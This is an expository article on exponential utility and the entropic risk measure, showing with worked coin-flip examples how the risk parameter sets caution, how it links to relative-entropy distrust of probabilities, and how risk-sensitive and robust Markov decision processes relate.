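# Risk-sensitive and trust-sensitive planning with exponential and entropic objectives

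## What are exponential utility and the entropic risk measure?

Risk-sensitive planning is the part of decision theory about choosing between uncertain outcomes when the chooser cares about more than the average outcome. Its most common objective replaces the plain average with an exponential one, which adds a risk parameter, β. Economists derive the formula from exponential utility. In finance, nearly the same formula is called the entropic risk measure, and engineers and machine-learning researchers use it to plan over many steps.

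A planner can flip a fair coin for $100 or nothing, or take $40 for certain. The flip pays 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50 on average, so a planner that ranks options by their averages prefers the flip. Many sensible people would take the $40. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), an overview of the field, gives a starker example, a choice between 1,000 with probability 0.05 and 50 for certain. Both options average 50, yet most people prefer the sure 50.

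### Utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function u assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the outcome is an uncertain amount of money X, the expected utility E[u(X)] is the probability-weighted average of u over the possible values of X. An expected-utility planner picks the option with the highest expected utility. If u is a straight line that slopes upwards, this is also the option with the highest average amount of money. If u bends downwards, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the planner is risk-averse and will accept a lower average amount to reduce the spread of possible amounts. If u bends upwards, the planner is risk-seeking.

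An expected utility has no natural unit, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The certainty equivalent converts it back into money. It is the sure amount c for which u(c) = E[u(X)], so the planner is indifferent between receiving c and facing the uncertain payoff X. The risk premium, E[X] − c, is the average gain the planner would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

A planner's risk aversion depends on how sharply u bends. The usual measure is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, a(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x). Dividing by the slope, u′(x), removes the arbitrary scale of u. The measure goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, first published in 1964, related it to the premium a person would pay to insure against a given risk. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) describes it as a measure of local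 risk aversion, meaning aversion at a particular level of wealth.

For most utility functions, this local coefficient changes with wealth. Suppose u is the logarithm of total wealth. A planner with $50 then values the coin flip at $36.60 and takes the sure $40. If the same planner starts with $100, the flip is worth $41.42, so the planner chooses it over the sure $40.

### The exponential case

Exponential utility is the function u(x) = −exp(−ax), with a above zero. The leading minus sign makes u rise with x. Its coefficient of absolute risk aversion is a at every level of wealth, and economists therefore speak of constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The certainty equivalent c follows in three lines:

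−exp(−ac) = −E[exp(−aX)]

c = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)]

C_β(X) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], with β = −a

The first line defines the certainty equivalent, the second takes logarithms, and the third renames the constant. C_β(X) is the entropic certainty equivalent. For a risk-seeking planner, β is positive, the utility function is exp(βx), and the same steps give the same formula.

With β = −0.01 per dollar, the utility of nothing is −1 and the utility of $100 is −exp(−1), about −0.368, so the coin flip has an expected utility of −0.684. The sure $40 has a higher utility of −exp(−0.4), about −0.670, so the planner takes it. The flip's certainty equivalent is C_β = −100 × ln 0.684, or about $37.99, which means the planner would pay a premium of up to about $12.01 out of the $50 average to avoid the risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's long shot, in dollars, has a much lower certainty equivalent for this planner,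 about $5.13.

For a fixed nonzero β, taking the logarithm and dividing by β doesn't change how options are ranked, but it does change what happens as β approaches zero. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the exponential alone approaches a constant rather than the mean. A planner with constant utility has no preference between any two options. But C_β(X) approaches the mean of X, so β = 0 can represent the risk-neutral planner.

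Under constant risk aversion, adding a sure amount m to every outcome gives C_β(X + m) = C_β(X) + m. This holds because exp(β(X + m)) = exp(βm) × exp(βX), and the first factor is not random, so it comes out of the average. The planner with β = −0.01 therefore values the coin flip at $37.99 whether it has $50 in the bank or $5 million. The standard complaint against exponential utility is that this is hard to believe of people. It is still a convenient simplification, because the planner can compare options without keeping track of what it already owns.

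Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, built their theory on the delta property, which means that adding a sure amount of money to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by the same amount. According to a reader's summary of their article, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), only linear and exponential utility have this property. Linear utility is risk-neutral, so a planner who wants the delta property and also cares about risk must use exponential utility.

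### The same formula as a capital requirement

In finance, the formula arose from a different question: how much capital must the holder of a risky position set aside? *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) explains that someone, such as a regulator, first decides which positions are acceptable. The risk of any other position is then the smallest sum of money the holder must add to make it acceptable.

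Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, get from here to the exponential formula directly. Let a position be acceptable if its expected exponential utility is at least the utility of having nothing at stake. With utility −exp(−θx), that condition reads E[exp(−θX)] ≤ 1. Adding capital m multiplies the left side by exp(−θm), and the smallest m that brings it down to 1 is

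ρ(X) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)].

This is the entropic risk measure, and it equals −C_β(X) with β = −θ. For the coin flip at θ = 0.01, it is −$37.99. The capital requirement is negative because the flip cannot lose money. Its owner could take out $37.99 and still hold an acceptable position. A bet that wins or loses $50 on the same coin is the flip minus $50, so it needs $12.01 of capital.

Doubling the stakes of that bet to $100 either way raises the capital requirement to $43.38, well over twice as much. Two separate $50 bets on independent coins require only $24.02, exactly twice the capital for one, because the entropic measure is additive over independent positions, as Föllmer and Knispel note in their survey, *Convex Risk Measures*. The measure therefore requires less capital when a stake is spread over several independent bets than when it is placed on one.

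Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath started the general theory of risk measures in 1999 with coherent risk measures, under which doubling a position always doubles the capital it needs. The entropic measure does not have this property. It belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which require only that diversification not increase risk, meaning that a blend of two positions never needs more capital than the same blend of their two requirements. Föllmer and Schied introduced this class in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (2002). Föllmer and Weber report that Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, and separately Heath, proposed it independently.

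All these capital measures share an axiom called cash invariance, which means that adding a sure dollar to a position lowers the capital requirement by a dollar. This is Howard and Matheson's delta property with the sign reversed. Föllmer and Knispel report a theorem of Bruno de Finetti that a convex risk measure whose negative is also a certainty equivalent must be entropic, with the plain expected loss as the limiting case. This explains why the economists' formula agrees with the financiers'.

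"Entropic" comes from relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P. It is the average under Q of ln(Q/P), where Q/P is the ratio of the two probabilities. It is zero when Q and P agree and infinite when Q allows something that P rules out. Relative to a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a relative entropy of about 0.02, and a coin that always lands heads has ln 2, or about 0.69. The entropic risk measure equals the largest value, over all alternative distributions Q, of the expected loss under Q minus a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, so β can represent distrust of P as well as risk aversion.

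### From one gamble to many steps

Most planning problems involve a series of decisions, usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case from the current state alone. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. For long or endless runs, planners usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of $10 now and at each of the next two steps gives a return of $10 + $9 + $8.10 = $27.10.

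The return is random because the transitions are random. A risk-neutral planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Howard and Matheson instead maximised the certainty equivalent, which they called the "certain equivalent", and gave one method for processes that end after a fixed number of steps and another for processes that go on forever. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process" and add that researchers still often use "risk-sensitive" to mean this one criterion. Part of the criterion's appeal is that the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product of exponentials, so a planner can work backwards one step at a time using a version of the Bellman recursion, the standard method for solving MDPs.

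The phrase "trust- and risk-sensitive planning" is much newer. It comes from the abstract of *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), which presents a theory of decision-making with limited resources. The paper represents a plan as a tree of successive events and gives every branching point its own parameter. Some branching points are chance events and others are moves by another agent. At each of these, the planner summarises the possible continuations with the same exponential certainty equivalent. A negative parameter at a chance event can express aversion to the risk or doubt about the probabilities. At another agent's move, a negative parameter means the planner expects the agent to do harm, and a positive one means it expects help. Where the planner itself chooses, the parameter measures how far it can depart from a default policy. This is a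 separate quantity, written α to distinguish it from β.

### Signs and letters

There is no consensus on which sign should mean risk aversion, as Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. They choose the sign that actuaries commonly use, which is the opposite of the one in C_β. The table lists the main variants, where X is the uncertain reward. Its last column describes the same planner in every row, the one who values the coin flip at $37.99.

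| Where | Formula | Risk-averse if | The $37.99 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_β, as defined above | (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)] | β < 0 | β = −0.01 |
| Ortega and colleagues | (1/α) ln E[exp(αX)] | α < 0 | α = −0.01 |
| Howard and Matheson; Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)] | γ > 0 | γ = 0.01 |
| Bahrami and colleagues | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)] | β > 0 | β = 0.01 |
| Föllmer and Schied (capital, so lower is better) | (1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)] | θ > 0 | θ = 0.01 |

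Papers differ in notation as well as in sign conventions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write γ for the risk parameter and β for the discount factor, while Bahrami and colleagues do the reverse. Both, like many machine-learning papers, use "entropic risk measure" to mean the certainty equivalent itself, without the change of sign that makes it a capital requirement. Some authors write the utility function as 1 − exp(−γx), and others divide that by γ. For positive γ, the choice between these forms doesn't matter, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes neither the planner's choices nor the certainty equivalent.

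For a random cost Y, a planner minimises (1/γ) ln E[exp(γY)]. A positive γ here means risk aversion, because the exponential gives extra weight to the largest costs. The expression has the same form as C_β, but the sign of its parameter has the opposite meaning.

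## What does the risk parameter control in a single decision?

For a single gamble, β determines how far above or below the average payoff the planner values it. The table shows this for the fair coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with β measured per dollar. The last column gives a common approximation to C_β that uses only the mean and variance.

| β | C_β of the flip | Mean + (β/2) × variance |
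|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | $6.93 | −$75.00 |
| −0.01 | $37.99 | $37.50 |
| −0.001 | $48.75 | $48.75 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| +0.01 | $62.01 | $62.50 |
| +0.1 | $93.07 | $175.00 |

The certainty equivalent C_β rises with β for any gamble with more than one possible outcome, because a lower β means a higher coefficient of absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth. It approaches the worst possible outcome as β goes to minus infinity, equals the mean at β = 0, and approaches the best possible outcome as β goes to plus infinity (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*).

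At β = −0.1, the value of the flip is already near its lower limit. The $100 outcome enters the exponential average as exp(−10), about 0.00005, while the $0 outcome enters as 1. The average is therefore almost exactly 0.5, so C_β is ln 0.5 / (−0.1), or $6.93. Raising the prize to $1 million would add less than a tenth of a cent to C_β. The probability of the bad outcome still matters. If the coin paid nothing only once in a thousand flips, the same planner would value a flip at $68.63, compared with an average payoff of $99.90.

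### A price on variance

When β is close to zero, the formula reduces to something simpler. Expand the exponential, then the logarithm, and keep the terms up to β²:

E[exp(βX)] ≈ 1 + βE[X] + (β²/2)E[X²]

ln E[exp(βX)] ≈ βE[X] + (β²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²)

C_β(X) ≈ E[X] + (β/2)Var(X)

A slightly risk-averse planner thus acts as if it subtracted |β|/2 from the expected value for each unit of variance. The next term is β²/6 times the third central moment, E[(X − E[X])³]. This moment is positive when the distribution's long tail is on the side of good outcomes. Later terms involve higher moments and higher powers of β. The flip has a variance of 2,500 and no skew, so at β = −0.01 the approximation gives $37.50, only 49 cents too low.

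The approximation is exact for a normal distribution, because ln E[exp(βX)] is then βμ + β²σ²/2, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, and all later terms are zero. A normal payoff with the same mean and standard deviation as the flip, both $50, is therefore worth −$75 to a planner with β = −0.1. Its value is negative because it has no worst outcome and this planner gives a lot of weight to rare large losses. The flip cannot lose money, so its value cannot be negative, but a planner that relied on the approximation would pay up to $75 to avoid it. Adding more terms doesn't help. The next nonzero term adds about $521, for a total of $446, but the flip never pays more than $100.

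Some planning software uses the approximation anyway. Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2021), in *RAPTOR*, describe a planner that estimates the mean and variance of the return from simulated runs and maximises mean + (β/2) × variance. They use the approximation because the exponential of a return can overflow, or exceed the largest number the computer can store. A risk-averse planner can also avoid overflow without approximating, by subtracting the worst simulated return from every return before taking exponentials and adding it back at the end. This works because adding a sure amount m to every return shifts C_β by exactly m.

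The approximation is reliable only when β multiplied by the spread of the outcomes is small, so a small β is not enough by itself. At β = −0.01, the approximation works well for the coin flip, but it values a 5% chance of $1,000 at −$187.50, when the true certainty equivalent is $5.13.

### Units and stakes

A planner can only take the exponential of a pure number, so βx must have no unit. If x is in dollars, β is in units of 1/dollar. Now rewrite the coin flip in cents, as 10,000 or nothing, and leave β at −0.01. Its certainty equivalent drops from $37.99 to about 69 cents. Nothing about the gamble has changed, but −0.01 per cent is a hundred times more risk-averse than −0.01 per dollar. The correct conversion is −0.0001 per cent. In general,

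C_β(kX) = k × C_{kβ}(X)

for any positive k, so multiplying all the outcomes by k has the same effect on the planner's relative caution as multiplying β by k.

This rule covers two situations that call for different responses. If only the unit has changed, β should change with it so that the planner's choices stay the same. If the stakes really are a hundred times higher, a planner with constant absolute risk aversion keeps its β and becomes much more cautious relative to the stakes.

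Babcock, Choi and Feinerman (1993), in *Risk and Probability Premiums for CARA Utility Functions*, calculate the premium a planner would pay to avoid an even bet to win or lose h. As a fraction of h, the premium is ln(cosh(ah))/(ah), where a = −β and cosh(ah) is the average of exp(ah) and exp(−ah). This fraction depends only on the product ah. With a = 0.0001 per dollar, the premium is 43% of the stake on a $10,000 bet and 5% on a $1,000 bet. The earlier coin flip is a sure $50 plus an even bet to win or lose $50, so at a = 0.01, ah is 0.5 and the premium is again $12.01, about 24% of the $50 stake.

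A value of β copied from another study therefore means little without its unit and the size of the gambles it came from. Agricultural economists copied values without this information often enough that two papers set out to correct the practice. Raskin and Cochran (1986), in *Interpretations and Transformations of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, found that the upper limit for "almost risk neutral" farmers ranged from 0.000001 in one study to 0.005 in another. They suspected that the confusion came partly from an imperfectly remembered theorem. Rescaling the money changes the coefficient, although rescaling the utility function does not.

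Raskin and Cochran's main example is a study that ranked ten ways of irrigating cotton in Arkansas by simulated income per acre, using risk coefficients that described attitudes to a whole farm's income. On a 100-acre farm, a coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar of farm income corresponds to 0.01 per dollar of income per acre, so the unconverted coefficients described farmers who were far less risk-averse than intended. When Raskin and Cochran converted the coefficients and ranked the strategies again, the set of best strategies changed in all four ranges of risk attitude they looked at. For risk-averse farmers, the new best strategy had not been among the top four before.

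They treat such conversions as approximations when more than the unit changes. A farmer may view risk to ten years' income differently from risk to one year's, and a farmer with several crops may not weigh the risk on one crop in proportion to its acreage.

Babcock and colleagues computed the premiums implied by the risk coefficients in six published studies, using the standard deviation of income as the size of the gamble. Some were hard to believe. One study found that risk aversion changed farmers' choices only at coefficients of 0.00125 or more, which meant that farmers would give up over 98% of the stake to avoid that study's gambles. Another study implied premiums of 84% to 99.6%, and Babcock and colleagues suggested that it described people "too risk averse to farm".

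The same difficulty arises in machine-learning papers. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) trained a simulated investor with values of a between 0.1 and 10, thousands of times the typical farm value. The investor had one unit of capital to divide among 30 assets with average returns between 0.5 and 4, so the large coefficients applied to small amounts. Increasing a made the returns less variable and lowered their average. Marthe and colleagues point out that researchers usually normalise the rewards in a Markov decision process, which reduces the problem with units. Some of the problem remains, because the spread of the total return can still grow with the number of steps even when the reward at each step is normalised.

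### Wealth and other gambles

By the delta property, adding the same sure amount to every outcome never changes which option is best. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property, given regularity conditions that *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* mentions. If wealth never affects the choice, −u″/u′ must equal the same number a everywhere. Solving this equation for u gives a straight line when a is zero and an exponential otherwise, up to scale and an added constant.

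The exponential planner can also ignore independent risks, because C_β is additive over them, just as the capital requirement is. If X and W are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

E[exp(β(X + W))] = E[exp(βX)] × E[exp(βW)], and hence C_β(X + W) = C_β(X) + C_β(W).

A planner with β = −0.01 values two tickets, each paying $100 if its own coin lands heads, at $75.98, twice its value for one. It can therefore evaluate a new gamble without considering the other independent gambles it holds. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, note that this is also convenient for economists, who often cannot observe a person's wealth or other risks. The gambles must be independent, however. If the second ticket instead pays $100 when the first ticket's coin lands tails, the pair pays a sure $100 and is worth exactly that.

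Mu and colleagues also dropped the assumption of expected utility, and required that a valuation never fall when a gamble improves and that it add up over independent gambles. For gambles with a limited range of outcomes, the only such valuations are C_β itself and weighted averages of C_β over different values of β. The averages can describe behaviour that no single β can, such as buying both lottery tickets and insurance for far more than their expected payouts. A planner that weights β = −0.01 and β = +0.01 equally values a 5% chance of winning $1,000 at about $353, and would pay the same amount to insure against a 5% chance of losing $1,000, though the expected payout is $50 in each case.

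A firm that delegates decisions can lose money if its departments use different values of β. Suppose one department has β = −0.01 and sells a coin flip for $40, while another has β = +0.01 and buys a different flip for $60. Each has made a good deal by its own standard, but the firm still owns one flip and is $20 poorer. Mu and colleagues prove that a firm can rule out such losses only if all its decision-makers use the same additive valuation.

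These results need tails that are not too heavy. If very large losses become rare too slowly, E[exp(βX)] is infinite for negative β, and the planner values the gamble at minus infinity even though its mean and variance are finite. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers valuations that are additive and never rank the riskier of two gambles with the same mean higher. It shows that if such a valuation must give a finite number to every gamble with finite variance, it must be the mean minus a constant times the variance. This is the rule that would have a planner pay to get rid of a free ticket. If the valuation must also cover gambles with infinite variance, it can only be the mean. The problem of infinite values does not arise when rewards are bounded and the task ends after a fixed number of steps.

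### Caution at high stakes

The usual objection to exponential utility is that a planner with reasonable attitudes to small bets has absurd attitudes to large ones. Take a = 0.01 per dollar, the planner that values the coin flip at $37.99. Its utility, −exp(−ax), is −1 if it refuses a bet and stays below zero however much it wins. A 50–50 bet that could lose L dollars therefore has an expected utility below −0.5 × exp(0.01L). This bound reaches −1 when L is $69.31, so the planner refuses every 50–50 bet that could lose $70, including one that could win a billion dollars. It also refuses a 99% chance of a billion dollars if the other 1% means losing $461.

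A smaller a raises the limit, which is ln 2/a for an even bet. For the planner to consider risking $70,000 on an even bet, a must be below about 0.00001. But the planner would then pay little more than a cent to avoid the uncertainty of the coin flip, so it is almost risk-neutral for stakes as small as the coin flip's.

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the problem goes beyond the exponential. His theorem assumes only that utility rises with wealth and bends downwards. In a companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), he gives the example of someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. That person must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount.

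Suppose a person with wealth W turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Then each of the 11 dollars above W is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the 10 dollars below it. Because extra dollars never gain value as wealth rises, dollar W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as dollar W − 10. If the person would still turn down the bet with $21 more, the value of a dollar falls by at least another factor of 10/11 over the next $21. After 42 such steps, which add less than $900, an extra dollar is worth under 2% of what it was at the start. Rabin gives a tighter bound of 1/2,000 for about the same increase in wealth. If extra dollars lose value this quickly, no prize can make up for a moderate loss.

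Rabin assumes that the person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. This is a strong assumption for most utility functions, but for an exponential planner it follows from a single refusal. The least risk-averse exponential planner that refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 has a ≈ 0.00091, and it refuses every even bet that could lose more than about $763. Utility functions whose risk aversion falls with wealth can also imply extreme refusals. In another of Rabin's examples, a person refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $105 only while their wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, that person must refuse an even bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

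The additive property can also make the planner refuse a large set of bets that almost anyone would take. Rabin describes a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who refused a single 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200. A hundred such bets together gain $5,000 on average and have a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything. The planner with a = 0.01 values one of these bets at −$35.54, so it must value a hundred independent ones at −$3,554 and would pay that much to avoid them.

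Rabin concludes that the falling value of each extra dollar doesn't explain why people dislike modest risks. He favours an explanation that combines loss aversion with a habit of judging each bet on its own. Loss-averse people measure outcomes from their current position and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Such a person can refuse a single Samuelson bet but accept a hundred of them as a package.

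The economists Cox and Sadiraj replied that the theorem is a problem for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income, according to the summary by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. If utility depends only on what the bet pays, refusals at different levels of wealth all concern the same short stretch of the utility function, from a loss of $100 to a gain of $110, so one can't link them into a chain. This is a fair defence of expected utility in general, but it doesn't help the exponential planner, which makes the same choices whether x stands for wealth or for income. Its attitude to one small bet fixes a, which in turn fixes its attitude to every other bet. Giving up expected utility isn't enough to avoid the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply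 to general theories of choice outside it.

Much of this dispute is about how to describe people. Someone who builds a planner can choose β to suit the stakes it will face, but one value works only over a limited range. By Babcock and colleagues' formula, the premium on an even bet is 2.5% of the stake when ah, the product of risk aversion a and stake h, is 0.05. It is 24% when ah is 0.5 and 86% when ah is 5. With a fixed, the planner therefore goes from nearly indifferent to risk to extremely cautious as the stakes grow a hundredfold. Its refusal to risk a modest loss for an enormous prize is not always a fault, and is one reason some researchers have proposed constant absolute risk aversion for AI agents.

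## Why does aversion to risk amount to distrust of the stated probabilities?

A risk-averse exponential planner values every gamble as if it cared only about averages but expected someone to shift the odds against it. For negative β,

C_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + θ KL(Q‖P) }, with θ = 1/|β|.

Here P is the stated probability distribution, Q is any alternative to it, E_Q[X] is the average payoff under Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. For positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty changes sign:

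C_β(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − θ KL(Q‖P) }.

Probabilists call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle.

### An opponent who pays to change the odds

The first formula describes a game in which the planner holds a gamble and an imagined opponent chooses the odds to make the planner's total as low as possible. Each unit of relative entropy between the opponent's odds and the stated ones adds θ to that total. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, calls this opponent an "evil alter ego".

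For the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, β = −0.01 gives a price of θ = $100 per unit. The table shows some of the opponent's options.

| Chance of nothing | Average payoff | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50.0 | $0.0 | $50.0 |
| 60% | $40.0 | $2.0 | $42.0 |
| 73.1% | $26.9 | $11.1 | $38.0 |
| 90% | $10.0 | $36.8 | $46.8 |
| 100% | $0.0 | $69.3 | $69.3 |

The opponent does best by raising the chance of nothing to about 73%. The total is then $38.0, which matches the earlier certainty equivalent of $37.99 after rounding. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the change, so small changes add little penalty and the opponent always makes some change. Raising the chance to 100% would add far more penalty than it would take from the planner.

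With β = +0.01, the planner has a helper instead. The helper raises the chance of the $100 to 73%, which lifts the average to $73.1. Subtracting the $11.1 penalty for this change leaves $62.0. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) makes the general point that the attitude to risk depends on whether one minimises or maximises over the alternative distributions.

The price θ also explains the limits of C_β. When θ is very high, neither an opponent nor a helper changes the odds much, so C_β is close to the mean. As θ falls towards zero, an opponent can make the worst outcome certain with almost no penalty, and a helper can do the same for the best outcome. At β = −0.1, the price is $10 per unit, so the opponent makes the coin almost certain to pay nothing, and the opponent's penalty accounts for nearly all of the flip's $6.93 value.

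### Why the formula holds

The opponent's best choice is the tilted distribution,

P*(x) = P(x) exp(βx) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(βX)].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With negative β, tilting moves probability from good outcomes to bad ones. In the coin flip, the weights are 0.5 for winning nothing and 0.5 × exp(−1), about 0.184, for winning $100. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%.

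To see that no other choice is better, take any Q and compare it with P*. The definition of P* gives

ln(Q/P*) = ln(Q/P) − βX + ln Z.

Now average both sides under Q and multiply by θ. For negative β, θβ = −1 and C_β(X) = −θ ln Z, so after rearranging,

E_Q[X] + θ KL(Q‖P) = C_β(X) + θ KL(Q‖P*).

The left side is the planner's total when the opponent picks Q. Only the last term on the right depends on Q. Relative entropy is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The total is therefore lowest at Q = P*, where it equals C_β(X). For positive β, the same steps give E_Q[X] − θ KL(Q‖P) = C_β(X) − θ KL(Q‖P*), which is highest at P*.

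Other proofs derive P* instead of starting from it. *DARC* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, sets the derivative of the opponent's total to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, treat both signs of β with one expression, which they call a free energy after a similar quantity in physics. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, reach the free energy from a different problem, finding the distribution closest to P that gives some quantity a known average. The solution is again a tilted distribution, so the opponent lowers the planner's average in the way that departs least from the stated probabilities.

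The formula also accounts for the factor of one half in the approximation C_β(X) ≈ E[X] + (β/2)Var(X). For small negative β, tilting lowers the average by about |β| times the variance, and the penalty adds back about half of that. Both amounts are exact for a normal distribution. The normal payoff with mean and standard deviation $50 was worth −$75 at β = −0.1 because the opponent lowers its mean by $250, to −$200, and the penalty adds back $125.

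Since C_β(X) is a minimum, it gives a guarantee about what happens if P is wrong. As QuantEcon points out, the planner's average under any distribution Q is at least

E_Q[X] ≥ C_β(X) − θ KL(Q‖P).

Suppose the coin really pays nothing 60% of the time, which is a relative entropy of about 0.02 from the stated odds. The planner with β = −0.01 can count on an average of at least $37.99 − $2.01 = $35.98, and the true average is $40. A more cautious planner starts with a lower guarantee, but it falls more slowly as the error grows. At a relative entropy of 0.5, the bound for β = −0.01 is −$12.01, which is useless for a gamble that cannot lose money. For β = −0.1, it is still $1.93. A planner can want this protection even if it doesn't think the tilted odds are likely.

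### A price or a limit

A planner who distrusts a model might prefer to limit how wrong it can be. The opponent may then choose any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ η without penalty, and the planner considers the lowest average payoff within that limit.

A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price. Charge the opponent θ per unit of relative entropy, but credit it with the η units it may use, so that the total becomes E_Q[X] + θ(KL(Q‖P) − η). For any Q within the limit, this is no higher than E_Q[X]. Its minimum over Q, C_β(X) − θη with β = −1/θ, is therefore a lower bound on the worst average. The best of these bounds is exact:

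worst average = max over θ of { C_β(X) − θη }, with β = −1/θ.

At the best price, the opponent uses exactly η units. For the coin flip with η = 0.111, that price is $100, the odds are again 73% to 27%, and the worst average is $37.99 − $11.09, about $26.90. The two planners face the same odds but value the flip differently, because only the planner who charges a price receives the $11.09 payment.

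Kim and Sreenath (2026) show in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that the relative entropy of the tilted distribution rises steadily as β moves away from zero, so a computer can find the right β by repeatedly halving an interval. It must repeat the search for each gamble because the right β changes. If the prize in the coin flip is $1,000 and η is still 0.111, the opponent's best odds are the same as before, so β must be −0.001. The planner with the limit then values the flip at $269, ten times as much as before, while the planner with a fixed β of −0.01 values it at only $69.

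With the limit fixed at η = 0.111, a planner values an even bet to win or lose h at −0.46h, however small h is. With a fixed β, the risk premium becomes a negligible fraction of h as h shrinks. Compared with a fixed β, a fixed limit avoids extreme caution at high stakes but makes the planner much more cautious about trivial bets.

Sometimes no finite β matches the limit. Moving all the probability to the worst outcome takes ln(1/p) units, where p is that outcome's original probability. In the 5% chance of $1,000, the worst outcome has probability 0.95, so making it certain takes only 0.051 units. An opponent allowed 0.111 units can do this, so the planner values the gamble at nothing, whereas the planner with β = −0.01 would still pay $5.13. With a finite number of outcomes, a limit has its own finite β only if it is below ln(1/p), although Kim and Sreenath write that every positive limit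 has one.

*InFlow* (2026), on planning seasonal energy storage, notes that a fixed risk parameter is a multiplier on a penalty, "not a fixed ambiguity radius". This distinction matches the one between convex and coherent risk measures. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that any coherent measure corresponds to a worst case over a fixed set of distributions, while a convex one in general needs a penalty. When a limit on relative entropy defines the set, the coherent measure is called entropic value at risk. Other penalties give other attitudes to risk, so the link between caution and distrust extends beyond the exponential case. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family of certainty equivalents of this penalized form, each with its own measure of distance between distributions.

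### Planning over many steps

In a robust Markov decision process (MDP), the planner does not know the transition probabilities exactly. It looks for the policy with the best expected return when an opponent chooses those probabilities from some set. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) showed how robust MDPs are related to risk-sensitive MDPs, which had been developed separately.

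With rewards instead of Osogami's costs, the result is that two planners have the same optimal action in every state. The first maximises C_β of the total return. The second maximises the worst-case expected return against an opponent who can change the transition probabilities at every step and incurs a penalty of θ times the relative entropy each time.

The proof applies the variational formula one step at a time. The certainty equivalent of the whole return equals the certainty equivalent, taken over the first transition, of the remaining value. At each step the opponent therefore shifts probability towards next states with low remaining value, and its penalties add up along the run. In the simplest case, two independent coin flips, it gives the worse outcome of each flip a probability of 73% and the better outcome 27%. The expected return is then $53.8 and the penalties total $22.2. Their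 sum is $76.0, the value found earlier for two tickets.

Osogami's theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and the opponent may use only transitions that have positive probability in the original model. In the basic version, the state and action determine the immediate cost. If the cost is random, the opponent can also change the cost's probabilities under the same penalty, and the planner adds up certainty equivalents of the individual costs. Osogami's paper prints the penalty as the relative entropy multiplied by the risk parameter, but under the paper's definitions it should be divided by the risk parameter.

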